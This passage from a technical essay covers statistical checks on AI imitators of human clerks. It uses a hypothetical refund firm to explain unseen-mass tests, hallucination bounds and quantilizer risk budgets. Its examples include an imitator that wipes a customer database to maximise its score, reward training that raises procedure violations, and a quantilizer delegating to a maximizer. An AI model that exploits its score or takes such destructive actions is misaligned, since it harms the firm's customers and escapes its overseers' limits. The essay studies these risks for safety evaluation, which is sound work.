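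This is much harder for a text model. Multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the probability of one exact letter, but an action type covers every letter that performs the same act. If each token in a 100-token letter has a probability of 0.8, the whole letter has a probability of about two in 10 billion, and 10,000 different letters like it have a combined probability of about two in a million. Subtracting that from one would give an unseen mass of 99.9998%, because nearly all of the model's probability is on other wordings, including other wordings of a full refund. Nobody can list every wording, so the firm has to sample letters and code each one by action type.

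Alternatively, the firm can have the model output a code for its decision before it writes the letter. The firm can then read the probability of each code, but it still has to check that each letter matches its code.

Other programs give each action a score proportional to its probability without computing the total, Z, that would turn scores into probabilities. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, adapts Good-Turing estimation to this case. An action with score s appears at least once in N independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − s/Z)^N. Dividing each sampled action's score by this probability compensates for the actions that the sample missed, which gives an equation for Z:

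Z = the sum of s/[1 − (1 − s/Z)^N] over the distinct actions in the sample.

For example, an action that should appear about once has a 63% chance of appearing at all, so its score gets a weight of about 1.6. After solving for Z, the firm could divide the total score of the 412 seen types by Z and subtract the result from one. This last step extends Braams's method, which estimates only the probability that the sample itself missed. If no action repeats in the sample, the equation has no finite solution, so the method can't help with whole letters, which almost never repeat word for word.

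### The difference and its error bar

Suppose the coders find that 118 of the imitator's 2,000 decisions are new, compared with 62 of the clerks'. The shares are 5.9% and 3.1%, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. For independent decisions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.059 × 0.941/2,000 + 0.031 × 0.969/2,000) ≈ 0.0065.

The 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.5 to 4.1 points. If the true shares were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 50,000. The imitator takes new actions about 1.9 times as often as the clerks, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.6.

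Each request has one decision from a clerk and one from the imitator, so the firm can also compare the decisions in pairs. An unusual request may lead both to take a new action. Suppose this happened with 20 requests, leaving 98 where only the imitator did something new and 42 where only the clerk did. The standard error is then 0.0059 and the interval is 1.6 to 4.0 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when unusual requests account for more of the new actions.

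If the firm skips the fresh decisions and compares the imitator's 5.9% with the Good-Turing estimate of 3%, clerks' private habits could explain most of the apparent excess. With such habits, the earlier estimate for a new clerk was 5.2%. Fresh decisions from many different clerks avoid this problem.

### A lower bound on total variation distance

The difference in unseen mass also limits how similar the two distributions can be overall. Their total variation distance is half the sum of |Q(a) − P(a)| over all action types. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they have no action in common.

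Let d be Q(U) − P(U), and suppose it is positive. Over the unseen types, the differences Q(a) − P(a) add up to d, so their absolute values add up to at least d. Since P and Q each sum to one, the imitator must give the seen types d less probability than the clerks do. The absolute differences over the seen types therefore also add up to at least d. The full sum is at least 2d, and half of it is at least d. If Q(U) is smaller than P(U), the same argument works with the roles reversed, so in general

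total variation distance ≥ |Q(U) − P(U)|.

For the firm, the estimated lower bound on total variation distance is 0.028, and the bottom of the interval is 0.015. The distance is also the smallest possible probability of a mismatch across all ways of pairing the clerks' decisions with the imitator's, so at least 1.5% of decisions would differ under any pairing. Merging types can't increase the distance, so the bound also holds for finer codings, including exact wording.

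A small difference in unseen mass doesn't imply a small total variation distance. Suppose clerks refuse 20% of requests and an imitator refuses all of them. Refusal is a seen type, so Q(U) is zero and the unseen masses differ by 3.1 percentage points, but the total variation distance is 0.8.

### How small an excess the firm can detect

If the firm is looking only for an excess, it can use a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, which requires the observed difference to exceed 1.645 standard errors. For the test to detect an excess 80% of the time, the true excess must be about 2.5 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84). The standard error is about 0.6 points when the true shares are close to 3.1%, so the smallest excess the firm can reliably detect is about 1.5 points. The table gives the result for other sample sizes.

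| Human decisions | Imitator decisions | Excess detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | Unlimited | 1.0 point |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.45 points |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.14 points |
| 37 million | 37 million | 0.01 points |

Imitator decisions are easy to generate, but more of them can't make up for a shortage of human ones. With 2,000 of each, the check would raise an alarm about 5.2% of the time if the excess were 0.01 points, hardly more often than if there were no excess. An excess that small can still matter, because a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% can make an action up to 100 times as likely.

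The difficulty is that the number of new actions the clerks take varies by chance. The firm can reduce this variation by testing only a narrow category of actions, named in advance. If clerks almost never destroy customer data, 2,000 decisions will probably contain no such act, and five by the imitator would be enough to raise an alarm. An imitator that destroys data in 0.34% of decisions would reach five about 80% of the time.

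An insignificant difference doesn't show that the imitator matches the clerks. If 70 of its decisions had been new, the difference would have been 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.5. The true excess could still be as much as half the clerks' rate. The firm should choose the largest excess it can tolerate before making the comparison, and pass the imitator only if the top of the interval is below that limit.

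### An early test on a disputed poem

Statisticians made a similar comparison long before modern language models. In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor attributed "Shall I die?", an anonymous 429-word poem, to Shakespeare. Ronald Thisted and Bradley Efron then tested whether the poem contained about as many words absent from Shakespeare's known works as would be expected in a new poem by him.

Sams and Matthews, in *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, an unpublished draft from the 1980s, set out the calculation. The known works have 884,647 words, and 14,376 different words occur in them exactly once. The expected number of new words is therefore

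14,376 × 429/884,647 ≈ 6.97.

This is the first term of the Good-Toulmin forecast, and the later terms are negligible for such a short text. The poem had nine new words. If Shakespeare wrote it, nine or more would occur about 27% of the time, so the count was consistent with his authorship.

Thisted and Efron also ran the test on poems of known authorship. *Statistics [02]: Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021) reproduces their results, in which the expected numbers account for how many rare words each poem contains.

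| Poem by | New words | Expected if by Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Jonson | 8 | 7.14 |
| Christopher Marlowe | 10 | 10.12 |
| John Donne | 17 | 8.06 |
| Shakespeare (the poem with most new words) | 14 | 7.89 |

The test correctly distinguished Donne from Shakespeare, but not Marlowe or Jonson, whose rates matched Shakespeare's almost exactly. One of Shakespeare's own poems had nearly twice the expected number. Thisted and Efron relied more on a different test, which compared words at several levels of rarity, and concluded that the disputed poem fitted Shakespeare about as well as his own poems did.

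Scholars have since rejected the attribution. Elliott and Valenza report in *The Claremont Shakespeare Clinic* that the method proved useless for samples as short as this poem. The poem is too short because nine new words in 429 are compatible with any underlying rate from about 1% to 4%, and Shakespeare's rate was 1.6%. Longer samples give much more information. At Shakespeare's rate, a play of 15,000 words should have about 243 new words, give or take 16, and Elliott and Valenza were able to use the tests on plays.

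The known works were also a poor match for the poem because most are plays. *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?* (Valenza, 1991) found good consistency among Shakespeare's plays but poor consistency between his plays and his poems. The firm would have the same problem if it defined the seen set from refund requests and then tested the imitator on warranty claims.

### New word sequences in human and machine text

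Studies of language models have measured both unseen masses directly. They treat the training text as the record and count how many word sequences in new human text and in generated text are missing from it. The sequence length, n, sets the coding, which is finer for longer sequences.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of such measures, called RAVEN, in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* They trained three models on 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, gave them the openings of 1,000 held-out passages and compared their continuations with the real ones. About 6% of the two-word sequences in the human text were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the shares were 31% in the human text and 17% to 22% in the models' text. The models produced more new sequences of over six words than people did.

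Three years later, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) reported the opposite pattern in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*. They built a tool to search the 334 billion tokens used to train Pythia, a family of open models. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training data ended.

| Sequence length | New in human text | New in text by the largest Pythia model |
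|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

Pythia's text was slightly more novel than human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. A figure caption in the paper states the reverse, but these numbers support the main text.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that their much larger models and training data may explain the disagreement with RAVEN. Another likely reason is that McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, while the Pythia figures come from unrestricted sampling. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia's choices, its text became less novel than human text for short sequences as well.

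These models are old, and current ones may behave differently. But in each study, the same model had too much novelty under one coding and too little under another. An imitator can likewise have too much unseen mass at one level of detail and too little at another.

### Recent comparisons of behaviour

Newer studies compare what people and models do instead of which words they use. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 models that simulate users of an AI assistant. They studied two tasks, coding and writing. For each task, they extracted the users' goals from 5,000 real conversations and gave those goals to each simulator. A language model then described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and reacted to answers. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters,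 which serve as action types.

They also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, to show how large a gap to expect from chance and ordinary differences between people. On coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.028 between the two groups of people. Between real users and simulators, it ranged from 0.246 for the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.608 for the furthest. The simulators missed some behaviours that real users showed and produced others that were rare among real users.

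Mehri and colleagues formed their clusters from real and simulated conversations together, so they did not fix a seen set in advance or estimate Q(U). Their results still show how much the coding matters, because every simulator appeared close to real users when they clustered the raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour. This happened because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

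An imitator that resembles humans closely in one setting may not do so in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the coding conversations. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored only 46.9 out of 100 for resemblance to human customers in customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

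### Copies in the human baseline and in the output

The human baseline is misleading if some of it is also in the training data. Merrill and colleagues first compared Pythia with the validation set of its training corpus, which should contain only held-out documents. They found that 2.4% of these documents, each cut to 1,000 tokens, occurred in full in the training data, and that 25% shared a sequence of at least 50 tokens with it. Compared with this contaminated baseline, Pythia looked more original than people at every sequence length. Comparison with the later texts showed that it was less original for long sequences.

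The same could happen to the firm if its system logs reopened requests twice. Suppose a fifth of the "fresh" decisions are copies of decisions already on file. Copies are never new, so the clerks' share falls from 3.1% to about 2.5%, and a perfect imitator appears to have an excess of 0.6 points.

Training the imitator on the fresh decisions would cause the opposite error. A program that only copied the frequencies in those 2,000 decisions would have an unseen mass of exactly 3.1% and pass, although it could never do anything that clerks had not already done. Mehri and colleagues warn of a similar overlap in their results, because UserLM-8b, the closest simulator on writing, had trained on the collection that their test conversations came from.

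Imitators can also reproduce memorised material. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2, a 2019 model, sometimes repeated passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. If an imitator memorises the firm's file, its unseen mass will be too low. If it memorised another retailer's letters before the firm trained it, it may copy actions from them that count as new for this firm.

Researchers separate copying from coincidence by comparing the overlap with what chance would produce. *StoryScope* (2026) looks for long word sequences that generated stories share with their human originals, beyond what shuffled human stories share. It flags 352 of 50,672 comparisons (0.7%) as high risk, and leaving out the flagged comparisons hardly changes the study's results. The firm could likewise flag copied letters and repeat its comparison without them.

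The amount of copying also depends on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that, for reproducing at least 50 tokens of training data, the model Comma scored 0.565 when it wrote without a prompt and 0.065 with a generic prompt.

### Changing the sampling temperature

Temperature controls how varied a model's choices are. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an imitator gives ten common actions 9.7% each and 300 unseen actions 0.01% each, for an unseen mass of 3%. Small changes in temperature have a large effect on that unseen mass.

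| Temperature | Imitator's unseen mass |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% |

Text models apply the temperature to each token instead of to whole actions, so the effect on actions is harder to predict. Merrill and colleagues measured the effect on copying by finding, at each token of a text, the longest sequence ending there that also occurred in the training data. The average length was 4.74 tokens for human text. For Pythia, it was 6.19 at the normal temperature of 1, 5.08 at 1.05 and 4.34 at 1.1. Someone could therefore match the human average by choosing a temperature between 1.05 and 1.1, without teaching the model anything about people. McCoy and colleagues found that every setting that made text more novel also lowered its quality by their measure.

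A comparison at one temperature is therefore weak evidence about another. The firm should test the imitator with the settings that the quantilizer will use, and repeat the test if they change. The firm may not control these settings in commercial models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, run without a temperature setting. It used Anthropic's Claude models through a program that doesn't let users set the temperature either and adds details such as the date to every request.

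### Too few new actions

An imitator can also fail to match the clerks by taking new actions too rarely, though a firm worried about strange behaviour might welcome that. Suppose only 10 of the imitator's 2,000 decisions are new, which is 0.5% compared with the clerks' 3.1%. The difference is −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to −1.8, which excludes zero.

The 2.6 points must go to seen actions. If the imitator spreads them in proportion to the clerks' habits, each seen action becomes only about 3% more likely. But if it puts them all on one action that clerks take once in 10,000 decisions, such as posting a tube of glue, it will take that action about 260 times as often as they do.

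Too little variety can also make a system tested on the imitator look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators dealing with the same AI service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. A firm that tested its complaints procedure on such an imitator would see few of the awkward cases real customers bring.

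## Why a correct total can sit on the wrong actions

Suppose the firm tests two imitators, and both take actions outside the 412 seen types in exactly 3% of decisions, as often as the clerks do. Imitator A divides this 3% among the unseen actions just as the clerks do. Imitator B takes the same actions in the same proportions, but in only 2.9% of decisions. In the remaining 0.1%, it wipes the firm's customer database, which no clerk would do.

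In 2,000 decisions, each imitator should take about 60 new actions, and about two of B's would wipe the database. Anyone who read B's 60 new actions would probably notice. But the test of totals only counts new actions, so wiping the database adds one to the total, just as a harmless new action would, and A and B pass equally often.

### What the counts leave out

No calculation from the demonstration counts can determine which unseen actions make up the clerks' 3%. The probability of obtaining the firm's record is the product of the probabilities of the 10,000 recorded actions, and unseen actions don't appear in that product. Moving the 3% from some unseen actions to others therefore doesn't change the record's probability. It also doesn't change N1, N2 or any other count, so any statistic the firm calculates from the counts has the same value whether the clerks' unrecorded habits are giving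 odd gifts or wiping databases.

B's 0.1% is just above Painsky's limit on any single unseen action, which is 0.099% for 10,000 decisions. But if that 0.1% were split evenly between two destructive acts, each would fall below the limit. To tell A from B reliably, the firm needs to know what the actions are.

### A theorem about false statements

In some settings, nearly all of a correct total must sit on the wrong items. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for language models, with statements in place of actions. P is now the distribution of statements in the documents that a model learns from, and Q is the distribution of statements that the model makes. The theorem has four assumptions:

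- Each of the n training documents is an independent draw and contains at most one statement.
- The documents contain no errors. P is positive for every true statement and zero for every false one.
- False statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

The last assumption, regularity, suits arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Knowing what other people ate doesn't help you work this out.

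The theorem also uses a measure of miscalibration, M. M is the total variation distance between Q and the true probabilities averaged within groups of statements that the model rates about equally likely. It is zero for a calibrated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's probability of making a false statement is at least

N1/n − M − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

If a calibrated model is trained on a million documents, 3% of them singletons, and there are a million falsehoods for every truth, then with 95% confidence at least 2.5% of the model's statements are false. With only 10,000 documents, the last term of the bound alone is 5.4 percentage points, so a singleton share of 3% gives no useful bound.

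The proof has four steps.

1. The missing mass P(U) is close to N1/n, by the guarantee for Good-Turing estimation.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements nearly as much probability as P does. Averaging within groups moves probability from unseen to seen statements only where a group contains both. Unseen statements are so numerous that this moves at most e^(−s) on average.
3. Each unseen statement has a chance of at most e^(−s) of being true. However the model divides Q(U), the expected part on true statements is therefore at most e^(−s), and the rest is on false ones.
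4. The two averages add up to 2e^(−s). By Markov's inequality, the actual loss exceeds 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3. The remaining δ/3 covers errors in the Good-Turing estimate.

In this setting, the model's output contains new statements at about the same rate as further documents from the same source, but almost all of the model's new statements are false, while every new statement in the documents is true. Imitator B is a milder case, with only a thirtieth of its unseen mass on the wrong action.

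Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. Their example is a model that divides a total probability of N1/n equally among the unseen statements and the rest equally among the seen ones. This model is almost calibrated, and its rate of false statements is at most N1/n.

Giving up calibration helps only if the model then generates fewer unseen statements. Das and Srivastava consider the case where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and at most one in a million is true. They prove that for any model, calibrated or not, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of Q(U) is on false statements. If the model spreads this probability widely, most of it falls on false statements, and if the model concentrates it on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones.

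Miao and Kearns tested the theorem empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They found the relation between singletons, miscalibration and false statements useful as a qualitative guide, but its coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data.

### When the model can decline to answer

The 2024 theorem has no questions in it, and no way for a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. In their version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. The training data pair questions with either the correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that receives an actual answer exactly once. With 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

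N1/n − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − M′,

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. M′ is a weaker measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model and the training data give answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/w.

For example, each person's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons and M′ is zero, the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

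The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. They show that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, apart from small corrections. No classifier can recognise the birthday of someone missing from the data, so the model must make errors.

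A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, so errors are not inevitable. But such a model is miscalibrated, because the training data contain answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit their claim to models that have had only their initial training on text, since later training can reduce errors while making calibration worse.

At the refund firm, referring a request to a supervisor is the equivalent of saying "I don't know." Suppose an imitator does this whenever it would otherwise try something new. If the demonstration data include referrals by clerks, the imitator's unseen mass falls to zero. It then fails the test of totals for taking too few new actions, even though it is safer than an imitator that passes the test.

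### Where actions differ from arbitrary facts

The parallel with refunds assumes regularity, but that assumption is too strict for a refund file because the recorded decisions contain hints about unrecorded ones. Kalai and Vempala exclude what they call systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 without having seen that pair of numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get the comparison wrong.

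A version of the bound also holds under partial regularity. If no unseen statement's chance of being true, or expected probability, is more than r times the average, the term 3e^(−s)/δ becomes r times larger. When a few unseen statements are recognisably far more plausible than the rest, r may be so large that the bound becomes trivial. An imitator that generalises well from the clerks' habits could therefore resemble A.

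For the cases in between, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) divides unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast remainder that satisfies regularity. Each frontier candidate has a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of truths to falsehoods among the model's frontier statements then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

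Suppose all of a refund imitator's new actions are on such a frontier, and each has a 50% to 90% chance of being something clerks would do. If the unseen mass is 3%, we would expect the imitator to take actions that no clerk would take in 0.3% to 1.5% of decisions.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As this share rose, the models correctly predicted more materials that entered a database after the training data ended. On held-out materials from the same period as the training data, the models proposed more correct new formulas as the share rose, but also more wrong ones. Repeating the training data three or five times removed the benefit, which Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute to worse calibration.

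In their theory, leakage is the part of a model's unseen mass that falls outside the frontier. They estimate it from how often new outputs recur in the model's samples, because outputs outside the frontier should rarely repeat. This method would fail on Imitator B, which wipes the database about twice in 2,000 decisions, while most of its harmless new actions occur only once.

### Learning the difference from good examples alone

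An imitator can generalise to the wrong actions, because demonstrations show what people did but not what they would refuse to do. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a program that can learn only rectangles.

In a refund version of their example, the firm plots each decision by item price and amount paid. The points lie near a diagonal because most refunds are close to the price. To fit them as well as possible, the program picks the smallest rectangle that contains them all and samples evenly from it. Most of this rectangle is far from the diagonal, and one corner represents a €500 payment for a €5 mug. A smaller rectangle would produce fewer absurd payments, but the program would need information about which payments are absurd to choose it.

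Hanneke and colleagues therefore let the learner query whether an item is invalid. They want a model that almost never produces invalid items and fits the data nearly as well as the best fully valid model in a chosen family. If the learner must return a member of that family, which they call proper learning, the number of queries can grow exponentially.

The proof uses boxes in d dimensions, which can represent d possible concessions to a customer. In the record, clerks grant one concession at a time. Any combination of fewer than d/6 concessions is acceptable, but a larger one is acceptable only if all its concessions are on a hidden list of d/3. The learner must choose a set of concessions for the model to combine at random. The set must include at least a third of the recorded concessions, and at most a quarter of the combinations may be unacceptable. Only the hidden list meets both conditions.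 The record doesn't show which concessions are on the list, and each question eliminates at most one of exponentially many candidate lists.

The problem becomes manageable if the learner's final model doesn't have to belong to the family. The learner fits a model, asks which outputs in a sample from it are valid, and refits to avoid every output found to be invalid. If this repeats too many times, the learner picks one of the fitted models at random. It keeps an output from that model only if some later model could also have produced it, and otherwise substitutes an action known to be valid. The number of questions then grows only logarithmically with the number of models in the family, and polynomially with the required accuracy.

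Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, show what can happen without such questions. In their example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose between two models. One draws evenly from the lower half and the other from the upper half. There are two possible worlds:

- In one world, every number in the lower half is acceptable, along with a long list of numbers scattered at random through the upper half. The demonstrators draw from the lower half and from the list equally often.
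- In the other world, the halves are reversed.

If the list is long enough, a record from either world almost always has about as many low numbers as high ones and no repeats, so the learner can't tell which world it came from. In at least one world, the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and that model's output is unacceptable with probability one. The test of totals wouldn't reveal this, because almost all the demonstrators' further actions would be new, and so would everything either model produced.

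A learner free to return any distribution can avoid errors by copying the record, but then it never does anything new. Wu and colleagues prove that it can do better if it knows that the set of acceptable actions belongs to a class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of actions that sets in the class can divide into acceptable and unacceptable in every possible way.

Their learner keeps every candidate set of acceptable actions that contains the whole record. It then picks the distribution with the highest unseen mass among those that place almost all their probability inside each of these sets. With enough demonstrations, that distribution's unseen mass is at least as high as the humans', and almost none of it is on unacceptable actions. The number of demonstrations needed is roughly the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error rate. The method is not computationally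 efficient, and it fails if the true set of acceptable actions is not among the candidates.

### Novelty and fit in real text

Language models' writing provides some evidence that new material from a model can fit its context less well than new material from people. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge whether individual expressions made sense in context, using 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The researchers measured each expression's novelty by how rare its word sequences were in the training text.

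Novelty had no detectable effect on whether an expression fitted in human writing. For OLMo, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty cut the odds of a good fit by about 16%, and for the larger OLMo-2 it cut them by about 38%. A smaller study of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers had only five passages from each model and could not search the models' training data.

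The result is a measured case in which people and models wrote with the same degree of novelty but different quality. However, an awkward phrase is much less serious than a wiped database, and newer models may write better.

### Testing categories separately

The firm can extend the earlier test of one category to a list of categories fixed in advance. With ten categories and an overall error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni correction sets the error rate for each test at 0.5%.

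Suppose one category is destroying customer data. Clerks never did this in 10,000 decisions, and Imitator B did it ten times in 10,000. If their true rates were equal, each of these acts would be equally likely to come from the clerks or from B. The chance that all ten came from B would be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, so B fails. Eight such acts would be enough to fail B, and if its true rate is ten in 10,000, it would reach eight about 78% of the time.

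A category test checks only the category's total, so an imitator can still match that total with the wrong actions. For example, the clerks' new payments above the purchase price might all be small gestures of goodwill, while the imitator makes tenfold payments equally often. Finer categories would separate the two, but each would contain fewer decisions, which would make the tests weaker. Some actions will also fall under "everything else" because nobody thought of a category for them.

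Kalai and Vempala's theorem also has a version for categories. If its assumptions hold in each category, the model's rate of false statements in a category is at least about the number of singletons in that category divided by n. This suggests that the firm should check most closely the kinds of action where singletons are common and past cases are a poor guide.

### Counting matches

The firm can also check whether the imitator's new actions match the clerks'. This check is derived from the Good-Turing formulas, not taken from a published test. For m fresh decisions on each side, the expected number of matching pairs of new actions is m² times the sum of P(a)Q(a) over the unseen types. For a perfect imitator, Q equals P, so the sum becomes that of P(a)², which the firm can estimate as 2N2/n². With 60 types seen twice and 2,000 decisions on each side, the firm should expect about five matching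 pairs from a perfect imitator.

If there were no matches, the firm would have good reason to suspect that most of the imitator's unseen mass is on the wrong actions. But the expected number of matches is too high if the types seen twice come mostly from one clerk's habit. The check also can't tell A from B, because moving a thirtieth of the unseen mass to the wrong action changes the expected number of matches by only about 0.2.

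### Having a judge label the new actions

A more direct method is to have someone label each of the imitator's new actions as acceptable or not. By the rule of three, if N independent decisions include no unacceptable new action, the imitator takes such actions at a rate below 3/N, with 95% confidence. Hanneke and colleagues note that the number of labels needed to check a finished model is inversely proportional to the tolerated rate.

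If the firm already accepts all 412 seen types of action, the judge can skip actions of those types. With an unseen mass of 3%, this removes 97% of the judge's work.

| Rate of unacceptable new actions below | Imitator decisions needed | New actions to label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 900 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 90,000 |

These numbers apply when the judge finds nothing unacceptable. Imitator B has a 95% chance of wiping the database at least once in 3,000 decisions, so 90 labels would usually be enough to catch it. The test of totals is limited by how few human demonstrations there are, but this method needs no more of them. If a quantilizer will select from the imitator, the firm may need one of the lower rows.

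The limits also depend on the judge. If the judge misses half of the unacceptable actions, the true limit is twice as high. Language models would be cheaper judges than people, but Saakyan and colleagues found them poor at a related task, identifying expressions that the writers had marked as not fitting their context. Leading models of 2025 scored below 20 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while random guessing scored about 2. A destroyed database should be easier for models to recognise than an awkward phrase, but they may not find a subtle fraud any easier.

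An action can also be acceptable without being one a human would take. An imitator could put its whole 3% on a harmless gesture that no clerk would make, and the judge would pass it. Some of the clerks' new actions may also be unacceptable. If the judge labels new actions from both the imitator and the clerks without knowing who took them, the firm can see whether the imitator's are worse.

The firm can use the rejected actions to retrain the imitator. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce a model's false outputs without stopping it from producing new outputs. The firm then has to draw and label a fresh sample from the retrained imitator before it can claim any of the limits in the table.

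## What a quantilizer does with the imitator's unseen mass

Imitator B wipes the firm's customer database in 0.1% of its decisions, but a quantilizer that selects from B can wipe it in 10% of its decisions.

Suppose the quantilizer keeps the best-scoring 1% of B's probability (q = 0.01), and the firm scores each action by how few complaints remain open afterwards. Wiping the database leaves none open, so it gets the highest score. The quantilizer therefore keeps all of the 0.1% probability that B gives to wiping the database, which is a tenth of the total it keeps.

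Write W for the set of actions the firm would never accept, Q(W) for the imitator's total probability on them and R(W) for the quantilizer's. Adding the inequality R(a) ≤ Q(a)/q over all the actions in W gives

R(W) ≤ Q(W)/q.

If every action in W passes the cutoff, the two sides are equal. The firm should plan for this case, because actions that exploit a flaw in the score are most likely to pass.

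*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably prompted generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. If the firm draws 100 actions from B and takes the best-scoring one, the chance of a wipe is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, almost the same as before. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

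Training a model for reward can amplify rare behaviour even more, because it has no fixed cap like 1/q. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that such training raised one violation of procedure from 1 in 48 attempts to 48 in 48. Across nine cases of another kind, the model committed violations in 0 of 36 attempts before training and 32 of 36 afterwards. By the rule of three, 36 attempts without a violation exclude only rates above about 8%.

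### Setting a risk budget

To keep the quantilizer's rate of unacceptable actions below r, the firm needs an imitator whose rate is below q × r. With q = 0.01 and r = 0.01%, the imitator's rate must be below one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million imitator decisions with no unacceptable actions. The table gives the number of decisions needed for other values.

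| Quantilizer's rate below | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 0.0001% | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

The firm may well need the last row. A quantilizer that makes 10,000 decisions a year and wipes the database in 0.01% of them has a 63% chance of wiping it at least once in a given year. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate must be below one in a million.

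If the firm accepts all the seen types, only new actions need labels, as before. It can also skip actions that wouldn't pass the quantilizer's cutoff, which leaves at most about 30,000 in three million to label. The result then holds only for that score and that q, whereas a limit on Q(W) holds for every score. If the firm changes the score, different actions pass the cutoff and it has to label again.

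These numbers assume reliable labels. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of fraud at all, no sample size can limit how often that kind might occur.

The limit is also an average over the requests in the sample. Suppose the imitator wipes the database in 1% of its decisions on a kind of request that arrives once in 10,000. Its overall rate is one in a million, but the quantilizer may wipe the database every time it gets such a request. The quantilizer's overall rate is still within the budget of 0.01% unless these requests become more common, which could happen if someone discovered the weakness and sent them on purpose.

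The firm should also set a separate limit for delegating decisions to another program. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid delegating to a maximizer, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, if delegating would be bizarre under the base distribution. When the base distribution is learned, the firm has to check that this condition holds. If the imitator delegates once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer may do so once in 100, and no cap applies to the maximizer's actions after that.

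### Why the earlier checks are too coarse

The rule of three showed that clerks delete customers' records in fewer than 0.03% of decisions. But this limit applies to P, while the quantilizer selects from Q. Even if the firm showed that the imitator's rate is also below 0.03%, the quantilizer's rate could be as high as 3%. Lowering the human limit to one in a million would take three million human decisions and would still not limit the imitator's rate.

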